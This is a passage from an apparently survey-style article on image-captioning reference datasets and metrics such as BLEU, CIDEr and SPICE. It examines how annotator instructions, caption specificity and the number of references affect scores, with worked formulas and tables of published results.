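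PASCAL-50S encouraged agreement more directly. Vedantam and colleagues asked workers for descriptions that others were likely to write, and showed them examples of captions they would reject. One example described where a man, a woman and a dog were in relation to a couch and to each other. They rejected it because it was too literal and other people probably wouldn't describe the scene that way. Workers who wanted to be paid therefore had a reason to leave out accurate but unusual observations. Some of the agreement in PASCAL-50S reflects this rule rather than how people would describe the images without it.

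Flickr30k, an older dataset of everyday scenes, used caption writers who did not know the people or events in the photographs, so their captions did not draw on personal knowledge. *Deep Learning Applied to Image and Text Matching* (2016) contrasts the kind of caption they wrote, "Three people setting up a tent", with "Our trip to the Olympic peninsula", which someone who had been there might write. The Flickr30k writers still chose different levels of detail. One might write that musicians were performing a piece, and another that someone was bowing a violin.

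Caption writers for some other datasets are asked for more detail. For VizWiz-Captions, Gurari and colleagues asked writers to describe everything that might be important to a blind person in photographs that blind people had taken with their phones. These captions average 13.0 words, compared with 11.3 for COCO by the same count, and contain more nouns and adjectives. Gurari and colleagues suggest that the writers may have made more effort for this audience and that the images may be more complex, so the instructions are not the only possible cause.

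More detailed captions did not agree more with each other. On Jas and Parikh's measure, VizWiz-Captions and COCO have similar distributions, with VizWiz-Captions slightly lower. Gurari and colleagues attribute this to writers giving different amounts and kinds of detail. Another reason may be that workers could press a button to enter a stock sentence saying that the image was too poor to recognise. At least one of the five workers did so for 31.5% of the images. The stock sentence shares almost no words with any real description, and it appears in some of the paper's low-scoring examples.

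The dataset *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) tests whether programs can describe objects that COCO's captions rarely mention. In a trial, people could not always name these objects either, and one writer called a red panda "a brown rodent". The researchers therefore kept COCO's instructions but showed writers a list of objects in the image, and told them they did not have to mention every object. The captions became more accurate and descriptive, but the list may also have influenced what people chose to mention. For one image, a writer without the list described a man and a woman in a boat on a canal, while a caption written with the list "Gondola, Tree, Vehicle" named the gondola and added "with a tree behind them".

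Most of these comparisons change both the images and the instructions. *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to isolating the effect of the instructions, because its dataset includes COCO's training and validation images. People described an image aloud while pointing at each thing with the mouse, then typed out what they had said. These descriptions average 36.5 words across the whole dataset. One, of a woman with a balloon, mentions dried twigs, light blue jeans and brownish hair. People evidently notice far more than COCO's captions include.

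For *DOCCI* (2024), annotators first listed the main objects and their attributes, then combined these notes into a draft. The finished descriptions put the most important information first and average 7.1 sentences.

At the other extreme are captions that researchers collected from the web, whose writers received no instructions from them. SBU Captions consists of Flickr users' descriptions of their own photographs. Conceptual Captions uses alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. Sidorov and colleagues note that its creators replaced proper names with general words such as "man" or "city", which made the captions easier for a program to imitate but removed much of their specific detail.

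| Dataset | Source of the captions | Captions per image | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Paid workers; important parts only, no names | 5 (40 for 5,000 test images) | 10.5 |
| Flickr30k | Paid workers who did not know the people or events | 5 | 12.4 |
| PASCAL-50S | Paid workers writing what others were likely to write | 50 | 8.8 |
| nocaps | COCO's instructions plus a list of objects | 10, plus 1 to estimate human performance | 11 |
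| VizWiz-Captions | Paid workers writing for blind people | 5 | 13.0 |
| TextCaps | Writers who had to use text in the image | 5, plus 1 for test images | 12.4 |
| Localized Narratives | Spoken descriptions, typed out by the speaker | 1 (5 for 5,000 COCO images) | 36.5 |
| SBU Captions | Flickr users' own descriptions | 1 | 12.0 |
| Conceptual Captions | Alt-text from web pages, without names | 1 | 9.7 |
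| DOCCI | Descriptions written in stages | 1 | 135.9 |

The caption lengths for COCO, Flickr30k and Localized Narratives come from Pont-Tuset and colleagues, and those for TextCaps, SBU Captions and Conceptual Captions come from Sidorov and colleagues. The other lengths come from each dataset's own paper. Small differences mean little because researchers count words differently. For example, published averages for COCO range from about 10 to 11.3 words, and *DOCCI* gives 41.0 for Localized Narratives, while Pont-Tuset and colleagues give 36.5.

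The datasets with the most detailed descriptions, such as DOCCI, generally have only one per image. Measuring agreement requires at least two, so we can't tell whether most people would mention a given detail or only the writer noticed it.

### How varied is the vocabulary?

Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *What's in a Caption?*, compared the language of four datasets. Only COCO contains still images. The other three consist of short video clips, which people may describe differently because things happen in them. One of their measures is the share of words that occur only once among all the captions of the same image or clip:

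| Dataset | Captions per item | Words used once within an item | Distinct words in the dataset | Words making up 90% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD (video) | about 35 to 41 | 11.8% | 9,455 | 944 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 20 | 21.6% | 22,780 | 1,636 |
| VATEX (video) | 10 | 24.9% | 31,364 | 1,363 |
| COCO (images) | 5 | 33.8% | 35,341 | 824 |

The share of words used once can't show that people agree less about COCO's images than about MSVD's clips, even though it is highest for COCO and lowest for MSVD. The share rises at every step as the number of captions falls, and it would do so even if people wrote in the same way for all four datasets. Suppose that one writer in ten would use a certain word for an image, and that writers choose their words independently. If a particular writer uses it, the chance that no other writer does is 66% with five captions and about 1.5% with 41. Jas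 and Parikh's measure is safer for such comparisons because it is an average over pairs, which becomes more reliable with more captions but isn't pushed up or down.

A comparison within COCO avoids the problem. Among the captions of an image, 55.8% of verbs occur only once, compared with 34.9% of nouns. Writers agree more about which things are in the picture than about how to describe what they are doing. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people use nouns such as "elephant" more consistently than verbs.

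In the last column of the table, just 824 words, about 2% of COCO's vocabulary, make up 90% of its text. The percentage is low partly because COCO is large, and a large collection gathers many rare words and misspellings. But 824 is also the smallest number in the column, even though COCO has the largest total vocabulary. COCO's writers mostly used a small stock of common words, yet 99.9% of their captions are different from the others for the same image.

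Chan and colleagues also estimated how often a writer has a real choice of next word. When only the preceding word is known, COCO's captions offer more than one possible next word in 54% of cases, compared with 95% in a large collection of Wikipedia text. From this and similar figures, they estimated that a ten-word COCO caption involves only about 3.5 choices. They argued that such predictable language encourages programs to write generic captions. But the same calculation gives 3.7 for Wikipedia, because most runs of three words are rare enough to have only one recorded continuation, whatever the text is about. The difference between captions and ordinary prose is clear only for pairs of words.

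Agrawal and colleagues compared COCO and nocaps more fairly by taking 22,500 captions of 4,500 images from each. The nocaps sample had 20% more distinct words and 21% more distinct four-word sequences. Its images also show more kinds of object (4.0 on average, compared with 2.9), so the writers had more to name. The effect of subject on vocabulary is even clearer in VizWiz-Captions, which describes photographs taken by blind people. Only 54.4% of its 3,000 most common words are also among COCO's 3,000 most common. The nouns it adds include "expiration", "thermostat" and "currency".

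### Language and culture

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) compares Dutch, German and English captions. It lists the design of the task and the writers' personal characteristics and culture among the possible causes of variation. These causes are hard to separate because captions in different languages often come from different projects with different rules.

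*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) made the largest comparison, using captions of the same 3,600 images in 31 languages. All the caption writers for this dataset, XM3600, were told to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired friend and to name things as specifically as was practical, so "young boy" was better than "young child", and both were better than "person". Berger and Ponti translated the captions into English and used a program to find which kinds of object each one mentioned. They also recorded which of 25 broad categories were visible in each image, to calculate how often people mentioned something that was there.

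Speakers of all the languages shared some preferences. On average, they mentioned animals, food and people in about two-thirds of the captions of images that contained them, but jewellery in only 7%. They differed most in whether they mentioned the sky, plants and mountains in the background. Speakers of languages from nearby places tended to mention similar things (correlation 0.34), as did speakers of related languages (0.26), but both effects are weak.

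XM3600 had only two writers per language, so a difference between two languages may just reflect how those four people write. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese on a larger scale, using COCO's captions and *STAIR Captions* (2017). The latter has five original Japanese captions for every COCO image, written by about 2,100 workers in total. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often as the English ones, and parts of the body 1.5 times as often. The English captions mentioned pens and other writing tools 2.1 times as often, and buildings and furniture 1.4 times as often.

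Culture may not be the whole explanation, because the instructions differed too. COCO's writers were told to leave out unimportant details, which discourages mentioning things like a shirt. The instructions for STAIR Captions, as Berger and Ponti reproduce them, were to describe what was visible without emotions or opinions, and included no rule about omitting minor details. In XM3600, where the instructions were the same for both languages, the Japanese captions mentioned clothing 3.8 times as often as the English ones. XM3600 had very few writers, though, while COCO and STAIR Captions had many. Both comparisons point in the same direction, which makes a real difference between the languages more likely, but its size remains uncertain.

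The picture also affects how much people say. Berger and Ponti compared photographs taken in Japanese-speaking and English-speaking regions. Writers in all 31 languages, including English, mentioned more things in those from Japanese-speaking regions.

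## What happens to a specific caption when the references are generic?

COCO's writers usually leave out minor details, so a program that mentions one may well use words that no reference contains. Those words lower the caption's BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE scores even if the detail is true. We can measure the drop using the generic references from the dog example. Two read "a dog catching a frisbee" and the third reads "a dog jumping for a frisbee". The photograph shows a German shepherd and a red frisbee.

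| Candidate | True? | BLEU-2 | CIDEr (single words) | SPICE (hand-made tuples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog catching a frisbee | Yes | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| a dog catching a red frisbee | Yes | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| a cat catching a frisbee | No | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| a german shepherd catching a frisbee | Yes | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Adding "red" lowers BLEU's precision because only five of the six words and three of the five word pairs now match. In SPICE it adds the tuple (frisbee, red), which matches no reference tuple. In CIDEr it lengthens the candidate's vector from √22 to √31.

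The false caption about a cat scores higher than the true one about a German shepherd on all three metrics because "cat" is one unmatched word and "german shepherd" is two. CIDEr widens the gap because "german" and "shepherd" are rarer than "cat". *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) warns that a caption can likewise keep enough common n-grams to score well on CIDEr-D while describing the wrong thing.

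For single words, the cost of an unmatched word in CIDEr is easy to calculate:

new cosine = old cosine × L ÷ √(L² + w²)

L is the length of the candidate's vector before the new word is added, and w is the new word's rarity weight. If the image's own references lack the new word, a rarer word lowers each cosine more. For "a dog catching a frisbee", L² is 22. In a dataset of 1,000 images, adding a word that occurs for 100 of them (weight 2.3) lowers each cosine by 10%, and adding one that occurs for a single image (weight 6.9) lowers it by 44%.

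One writer mentioning a detail is enough for it to raise a caption's BLEU and SPICE scores, but may not be enough for CIDEr. Suppose all the references are identical except that some include "red". A caption exactly matches one group or the other, depending on whether it includes "red", so adding the word raises CIDEr only if more than half of the writers used it, however rare the word is. When the references have less in common, a detail that only a minority of writers mention can raise CIDEr.

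### Making one program more specific

Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off on real images in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*. They made a single program write more or less specific captions without retraining it, so any change in its scores came from the captions themselves.

A captioning program writes one word at a time, estimating how likely each word is to come next. Kornblith and colleagues trained theirs to make this estimate both with the image and without it, by hiding the image in half of the training examples. They then combined the two estimates:

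score of a word = probability without the image × (probability with the image ÷ probability without the image)^γ

The program writes the word with the highest score. The number γ (gamma) is called the guidance scale. When γ is 1, the score is the word's probability given the image. At higher values, the score depends more on how much the image raises that probability.

Suppose the program gives "dog" a probability of 60% with the image and 5% without it, and gives "beagle" 20% with the image and 0.1% without it. At a guidance scale of 1, "dog" scores 0.6 and "beagle" scores 0.2, so the program writes "dog". At a scale of 2, "dog" scores 0.05 × 12² = 7.2 and "beagle" scores 0.001 × 200² = 40, so it writes "beagle".

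Kornblith and colleagues tried six guidance scales on COCO's test images. To measure specificity, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the test image closest to each caption, and counted how often it was the image the caption was generated for.

| Guidance scale | Average words | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Right image picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.6 | 36.1 | 126.1 | 26.5% |
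| 1.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 124.1 | 31.3% |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 31.5 | 113.2 | 36.6% |
| 2.0 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 78.6 | 44.6% |
| 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 41.7 | 49.4% |
| 4.0 | 19.9 | 6.5 | 17.3 | 44.7% |

Between 1 and 2, CIDEr fell by 38% and BLEU-4 by 42%, while CLIP picked the right image far more often. METEOR and ROUGE also fell. The captions stayed about the same length, so the length penalties cannot explain the drop. Retrieval with a larger matching model also improved, from 40.1% to 64.9%, so the gain does not depend on CLIP alone. Similar trade-offs appeared on nocaps, Conceptual Captions and the older Flickr8k dataset.

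The first gains in specificity lowered CIDEr only slightly. Raising the scale to 1.2 improved retrieval by almost 5 percentage points and lowered CIDEr by 2 points.

In the examples, guidance changed "birds" to "crested cranes" and "car" to "station wagon", although the reference printed with the car photograph also has "car". For a picture of an insect, the unguided caption has "a large brown and black insect", the caption at a guidance scale of 2 has "dragonfly", and the printed reference has "a bug".

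Kornblith and colleagues also captioned 8,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Without guidance, 1.9% of the captions named a breed, and 61.7% of those names were correct. At a guidance scale of 2, 42.4% named a breed, and 58.5% of the names were correct. The program could evidently identify breeds more often than it did without guidance. But errors also rose, even though accuracy was similar. The share of all captions that named the right breed rose from about 1% to about 25%, while the share that named a wrong one, a mistake the program could avoid by writing "dog", rose from about 1% to about 18%.

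### Did people prefer the specific captions?

Kornblith and colleagues showed people 4,945 COCO images, each with one caption generated at a guidance scale of 1 and another at 2. One person judged each pair.

| Question | Preferred scale 1 | Preferred scale 2 | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better (asked alone) | 48.0% | 49.8% | 2.2% |
| More descriptive (asked alone) | 47.7% | 49.5% | 2.8% |
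| Better (both questions together) | 50.5% | 46.6% | 2.9% |
| More descriptive (both questions together) | 45.8% | 52.7% | 1.5% |

When people answered only one of the questions, the differences were not statistically significant. When they answered both, they found the unguided captions slightly better and the guided ones more descriptive. Seeing the two questions together probably led them to judge detail and quality separately.

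The raters were almost evenly divided about captions whose CIDEr scores differed by more than a third. This is good evidence that CIDEr exaggerated the loss of quality, but weaker evidence that the specific captions were better, since people hardly favoured them even when asked about detail.

Poor grammar is one likely reason for the lower scores. At a guidance scale of 2, the program often dropped articles, as in "calico colored cat sitting on blue chair outside", and it wrote "skis and pair of skis on linoleum floor". At 3, CLIP picked the right image most often, but the program repeated words ("woody woody") and invented others ("misshappi", "dingroomy"). At 4, the captions became twice as long and CLIP picked the right image less often.

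CIDEr therefore fell because some of the new details were true but missing from the references, some were false, and some sentences were badly written. The experiment does not separate these causes. Leaving out "a" or "the" also breaks up n-grams that would otherwise match, so a caption can lose points for style even when its details are in the references.

### Common and rare objects in SPICE

SPICE has no rarity weights, so an unusual true detail lowers the score no more than an ordinary one if the references omit it, and raises the score no more if they include it. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) showed how well a program could score by naming only common things. Their program could recognise just ten kinds of object: man, person, tree, ground, shirt, wall, sky, window, building and head. It put whatever it found into a fixed sentence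 beginning "There is a".

This program got a SPICE score of 0.11, while a 2018 captioning model trained specifically to write distinctive captions got 0.10. The program's fixed sentences were also shorter, averaging 6.4 words compared with the model's 9.1. A version of the program that could recognise 500 kinds of object scored at least 0.3.

The references in this test, however, were detailed labels rather than ordinary captions. Wang and colleagues used 1,076 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people labelled the objects, attributes and relations in each image. The labels include things people seldom mention in a caption, such as walls and the ground. They also produce so many reference tuples that any short caption has low recall. If an image had 50 reference tuples, a caption with three correct statements and no errors would score only 6/53 = 0.11. With COCO's captions as references,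 the same captioning model scored about 0.20.

The test therefore shows the effect of equal weights, not that a list of common objects would beat a captioning model on COCO. Matching "tree" adds as much to the score as matching "gazebo", and a program is more likely to identify the tree correctly.

Wang and colleagues proposed a metric called SPICE-U to correct this. It first gives each object, attribute or relation a uniqueness value:

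uniqueness = images without it ÷ all images

Trees appear in 28,186 of COCO's 113,287 training images, so "tree" has a uniqueness of 0.75. The program adds up the values for everything in the caption, then compares the total with those of other sets of the same size, drawn from the caption and the references:

caption uniqueness = (caption's total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

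SPICE-U is the harmonic mean of caption uniqueness and the ordinary SPICE score. In Wang and colleagues' example, an image contains a person, a table and an elephant, with uniqueness values of 0.75, 0.87 and 0.98. "There is a table" and "There is an elephant" both have a SPICE score of 0.5, but their caption uniqueness is 0.52 and 1, so their SPICE-U scores are 0.51 and 0.67. "There is a person" is also true, but its SPICE-U score is 0.

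On PASCAL-50S, the dataset with 50 references per image, SPICE-U had a correlation of 0.767 with human preferences, the highest of the metrics tested. The others included SPICE, ROUGE (0.732), METEOR (0.710) and BLEU-4 (0.581). But when the test was to pick the caption people preferred, SPICE-U was about as accurate as SPICE.

The formula can also reward a false detail. Wang and colleagues write that a rare but incorrect object brings no additional reward, which is true when a caption names only one object. But suppose a caption of the elephant image names only the person and the table. Both are in the image, but they are the two most common objects, so the caption's uniqueness and SPICE-U score are 0. If the caption replaces the table with a zebra, which is not in the image and has a uniqueness of 0.99, its SPICE score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but its SPICE-U score rises to 0.37.

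SPICE-U changes how much each match counts, but a caption's content still has to match a reference, so it doesn't solve the problem of generic references either. If none of the reference writers had mentioned the elephant, "There is an elephant" would score 0.

Wang and colleagues also tried a milder way of making captions more specific. They took a program's ten most probable captions for an image and chose among them after lowering the scores of generally common sentences. For one program, this raised SPICE-U from 23.7 to 25.3 (on a scale of 100) and lowered CIDEr from 108.1 to 106.4. The share of captions with an invented object also fell, from 8.7% to 7.8%. The changes were small because the method could choose only from captions to which the program already gave a high probability, and some made little difference, such as replacing a "group" of giraffes with a "herd".

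### Training programs on the score

Researchers also use these metrics to train captioning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program writes a caption, receives the metric's score as a reward, and learns to write captions that score higher. If the metric gives generic captions higher scores, the program learns to write generic captions.

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) first trained a program to imitate COCO's captions. They then trained it further using CIDEr, CLIP's estimate of how well the caption fits the image, or a combination of the two as the reward. With the CLIP reward alone, the program tended to produce garbled captions. One described rows of planes outside a terminal and ended in "motion position area motionn". They therefore trained CLIP's text component to detect bad grammar, using captions in which they had repeated,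 removed or shuffled words, and added its grammar score to the reward.

They scored the programs with COCO's references and with a new set of detailed ones. For the new set, five people per image wrote captions that had to cover the background, the objects and the relations between them.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr, COCO references | CIDEr, detailed references | Right image picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
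| Imitation only | 32.5 | 110.3 | 13.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 124.9 | 12.8 | 20.9% |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 37.7 | 124.6 | 13.0 | 24.4% |
| CLIP | 6.2 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 19.3 | 35.8% |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by almost 15 points without making the captions any better at identifying their images. Training on CLIP and grammar lowered the CIDEr score but made the captions better at identifying their images. CLIP picked the right image for 29.5% of the human captions. This test favours the programs trained on CLIP, since CLIP also picked the images.

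The two columns of CIDEr scores are stronger evidence. The program trained on CIDEr scored far higher than the one trained on CLIP and grammar when the references came from COCO, but lower when the references were detailed. Both tests used the same formula. The references were not the only change, because half of the images in the second test came from the web instead of COCO, but both programs captioned the same images in each test.

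In one example, the program trained on CLIP and grammar included "a blue sign" in its caption about people riding bicycles on a street. None of the five COCO references mentions a sign, though one names the Burger King the cyclists are passing. The caption from the program trained on CIDEr mentioned only the people, the bikes and the street.

People preferred captions from the model trained on CLIP and grammar to captions from the model trained on CIDEr, by 51% to 31%, with 18% ties. The gap was widest for descriptions of the background (54% to 25%). Ten people judged each pair, but there were only 50 images.

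Making captions more specific doesn't always lower CIDEr. *Compare and Reweight* (Wang et al., 2020) gave the more distinctive human captions of each image more weight in training, and reports gains in both distinctiveness and CIDEr for a range of captioning programs. This probably works because the programs learn the kinds of detail that COCO's writers sometimes mention, which other references may therefore contain.

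### How far stock captions can go

If references are generic enough, a program may not need to write new captions. Wang and colleagues found that the most common caption in COCO's training data, "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", appears word for word 160 times. They took the five most common captions and, for each validation image, kept only those that mentioned something absent from the picture. In 73% of the images, a leading program of the time assigned a higher probability to one of these false captions than to at least one of the human captions. The false caption only had to outscore the least probable of several human captions, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

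Chan and colleagues asked how few training captions could match the BLEU-4 score of the best program. They searched for a small set of captions in which every test item had at least one that scored well enough. The paper gives two sets of results:

| Dataset | Captions needed, according to the text | Captions needed, according to the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MSVD (video) | 43 | 58 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 156 | 197 |
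| COCO (images) | Not computed | 1,578 |

The text also reports that 58 captions for MSVD and 289 for MSR-VTT give almost the highest possible scores. It says COCO would have taken too much computing, but the figure includes it. The conference version by Chan and colleagues has the same discrepancies, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even the larger numbers are small compared with the roughly 590,000 distinct captions in COCO's training data.

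No real program could do this, because the researchers chose the captions by comparing them with the test references. A program would have to choose a stock caption using only the picture. The video datasets' many references also make BLEU matches more likely. On the other hand, the search may have missed smaller sets, and it required every item to reach the score that the best program reached only on average.

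In a related test, Chan and colleagues gave each COCO image a caption written for another image that shared an object label, again choosing whichever caption scored best. The average BLEU-4 was 0.68, compared with 0.41 for the best program, although averages of single-caption scores are not strictly comparable with a score for a whole test set. A sentence can therefore get a high BLEU score even if it fits more than one picture.

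### Long captions from newer models

Most of the programs in these experiments are now outdated. General-purpose models that accept images usually write several sentences unless asked for fewer, so their captions match COCO's references much less closely.

Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 for a brief description of each COCO test image, then for an ordinary one. Here are four of the six:

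| Model | Words, brief | CIDEr, brief | Words, ordinary | CIDEr, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10.2 | 142.2 | 43.3 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.5 | 69.6 | 49.5 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS | 8.8 | 125.1 | 29.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 22.2 | 46.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |

The prompt change cut InstructBLIP's score fiftyfold without making the model fifty times worse at describing images. We can learn little from these scores about the effect of detail, because caption length changed too. In CIDEr-D, a caption whose length differs from a reference's by 20 words keeps 0.4% of its similarity to that reference, and one that differs by 33 words keeps less than a millionth. The length penalty can reduce a long caption's score to almost nothing even if the caption contains every word in the references.

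The same penalty may explain why *X-Fusion* (2025) reports a CIDEr score of 0.00001 between COCO's human captions and long captions by the model InternVL. The paper attributes the low score to the small overlap in n-grams. But captions of the same picture very likely share some n-grams, so length is probably the larger cause.

Longer references don't restore CIDEr's usefulness. *ReflectCAP* used references about as long as the captions, and still reports CIDEr scores below 4 for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B. SPICE scores were around 17, not far below those of ordinary COCO captions. Two people who write a paragraph about the same picture may mention many of the same things but will seldom use the same sequences of words. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), which trains models to write detailed captions, calls CIDEr "highly unreliable" for evaluating them.

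Some long captions deserve lower scores. *MM-SeR* (2025) found that longer outputs from LLaVA-1.5 tended to contain more invented details. A reader might reasonably prefer one correct sentence to a paragraph with two mistakes.

In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated detail from length. They took one human caption for each of 5,000 COCO images and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each caption in two ways. The "verbose" version used more words to express the same content, and the "composite" version added details from the image's other four references. CLIP then ranked all 5,000 images by how well they fitted each caption. The correct image had an average rank of 12 for the composite captions, 27 for the originals and 34 for the verbose ones. Participants in a 30-person study preferred composite captions to verbose ones of the same length.

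### Is the lower score a mistake?

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the usual aim of image captioning is "to write the text that a human annotator would have written". Most people following COCO's instructions would call the cranes "birds". A program that writes "crested cranes" departs from that aim, so a metric of typicality such as CIDEr correctly gives that caption a lower score.

People also have good reasons to leave details out. Kapur and colleagues note that an overly specific description takes more effort to read and can lead to wrong inferences. Someone who hears that a man in a blue shirt is crossing the road may wonder why the shirt matters. Specific claims are also more likely to be wrong, as the incorrect dog breeds show.

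This defence doesn't apply when people use the same score to measure general quality, since CIDEr ranks the false caption about a cat above the true one about a German shepherd. It also doesn't apply when the reader wants detail. In *MONET* (2026), people compared captions of 5,000 images. They were warned that long captions might contain fabricated content, but they still ranked the long captions by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B above the images' original captions.

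Even the typical writer may not choose the details readers want. Participants in the study by Kapur and colleagues also preferred the composite captions to the original human ones, after the researchers accounted for length. The composite captions were built from details that COCO's own writers had mentioned. But including a detail that only one or two of the five writers mentioned could still lower a caption's CIDEr score.

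## How does the number of references change a score?

A true detail may go unmatched because none of the five people who described the image mentioned it. Captions from more people make a match more likely. They also change the scores, often by a lot, so a higher score doesn't mean that the metric now assesses captions more accurately.

### The same kind of caption with five and 40 references

Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored it as though a program had written it. They did this with five references per image, and with 40 for the random 5,000 images that have them:

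| Metric | 5 references | 40 references | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.663 | 0.880 | +33% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.469 | 0.744 | +59% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.321 | 0.603 | +88% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 | +117% |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 | +33% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 | +29% |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 | +7% |

BLEU pools the n-grams of all the references. Each new reference adds n-grams and removes none, so the precisions can only rise or stay the same. Precision rises most for long n-grams because five people seldom use the same run of four words. Occasionally, a new reference lowers the score through the brevity penalty. An eight-word caption gets no penalty if its only reference has six words. But a second reference of nine words is closer in length, so BLEU uses that one and multiplies the score by e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88.

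METEOR and ROUGE-L rise because the best match among 40 references is usually closer than the best among five. CIDEr-D averages over the references, so adding more from similar writers should leave the expected score unchanged. It probably rises slightly because the two columns cover different sets of images and because the rarity weights, which come from the references, also change.

Programs' scores follow the same pattern. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists COCO server results for the leading systems of the time. The paper's own system scored 36.9 on BLEU-4 with five references and 68.5 with 40, while its CIDEr score rose only from 117.9 to 120.5. The number of references can also reverse a close ranking. On METEOR, the SCST system scored higher than the Adaptive system with five references (27.0 to 26.4) but lower with 40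 (35.5 to 35.9).

*Cross-validating Image Description Datasets and Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Gaizauskas, 2016) scored human captions from eight datasets by comparing each caption with the others for the same image. BLEU was highest for the datasets with many captions per image and lower for a dataset that left only two references for each caption. On PASCAL-50S, which has 50 captions per image, the median BLEU score (apparently for single words) was 1.00, the highest possible. With only five captions per image, the scores fell to the same range as for the other datasets. Wang and Gaizauskas advise against using BLEU with very many references because more of the matches are accidental.

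Their ROUGE scores did not depend on the number of references, because their software averages the scores over the references. The COCO server uses the best match instead, so its ROUGE-L scores rise with more references.

### Why SPICE falls

SPICE scores should instead fall as references are added. SPICE merges the statements from all the references, and each new reference adds some that a one-sentence caption has no room for. If a caption contains six statements and all of them match, its score is 12/36 = 0.33 when the merged references contain 30 statements, and 12/156 = 0.08 when they contain 150.

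Anderson and colleagues report very low scores on COCO's 40-reference images: 0.074 for human captions, 0.064 for the best of 15 programs and 0.008 for random captions. Even a caption with no errors can score only about 0.08, so the human score doesn't mean that 93% of what people wrote was wrong.

The COCO leaderboard seems to contradict this, but almost certainly only because it multiplies SPICE scores by 100 for five references and by 1,000 for 40. It lists the system from the 2017 paper on bottom-up attention at 21.5 with five references and 71.5 with 40. Without the multipliers, the scores would be 0.215 and 0.0715, a fall of two-thirds.

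The formula supports this reading, because a score of 0.715 is possible only if the merged references contain fewer than 1.8 times as many statements as the candidate. That is very unlikely for captions written by 40 people. The other systems' 40-reference scores, divided by 1,000, are between 0.065 and 0.069, slightly above those of the 2015 programs that Anderson and colleagues tested.

*MAT* (2017) reports a SPICE score of 18.9 with five references, and warns that it isn't comparable with the 40-reference scores of Anderson and colleagues, which are about a third as high. A reader who overlooked the different number of references would wrongly conclude that captioning programs had become three times as good within a year.

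### How likely is another writer to use the same word?

Chen and colleagues' model of word choice also predicts how often one person's words will match other people's. In the model, p is the probability that a writer uses a certain word when the thing it refers to is visible. One person's caption is the candidate, and k other people's captions are the references. The model assumes that p is the same for every image containing the thing, that writers choose independently, and that nobody uses the word when the thing is absent.

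If q is the share of images that contain the thing, the expected counts per image are:

- References that contain the word: kpq
- Matches, counting one for each reference that shares the word with the candidate: kp²q
- Misses, where the candidate contains the word but no reference does: qp(1 − p)^k

Precision is the number of matches divided by matches plus misses. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of references that contain the word. In both, q cancels out:

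human precision = pk ÷ (pk + (1 − p)^k)

human recall = p

Recall doesn't depend on the number of references, k, because more references contain more uses of the word and the candidate matches the same share of them. Precision rises quickly with k. If one writer in five uses the word (p = 0.2), precision is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20 with one reference and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33) = 0.75 with five.

| Chance that a writer uses the word | Precision, 1 reference | Precision, 5 references | Precision, 40 references |
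|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are slightly higher than the chance of a match in BLEU, because the model counts a word that three references share as three matches. The chance that at least one of k references contains the word is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A word that one writer in five uses has a 67% chance of appearing in at least one of five references. A word that one writer in twenty uses has a 23% chance with five references and an 87% chance with 40.

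Forty references would remove much of the penalty for unusual true details in BLEU and SPICE, because a detail matches if even one reference mentions it. CIDEr scores would change much less because CIDEr averages over all the references. If one writer in twenty mentions a detail, about 5% of the references will contain it, however many there are.

Chen and colleagues compared the model with COCO's captions, using four references per image. The measured precision and recall of 1,000 words were close to the predicted curve. With one reference instead of four, precision fell and recall stayed the same, as the model predicts.

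The model also predicts that precision approaches 1 as the number of references grows, but this assumes that nobody names a thing that isn't there. Real writers make mistakes, like the one who described an airport as a bowling rink. A large enough set of references will contain some such mistakes, and a false caption can then match them.

### Do more references make a metric more accurate?

COCO has 40 references for some images because of an experiment by Vedantam and colleagues. They collected 120 captions for each of 50 images and formed 179 pairs of candidate captions. People judged which caption in each pair was more similar to the references, and a metric was correct if it gave that caption the higher score. The researchers tested single-word versions of BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr with up to 100 references.

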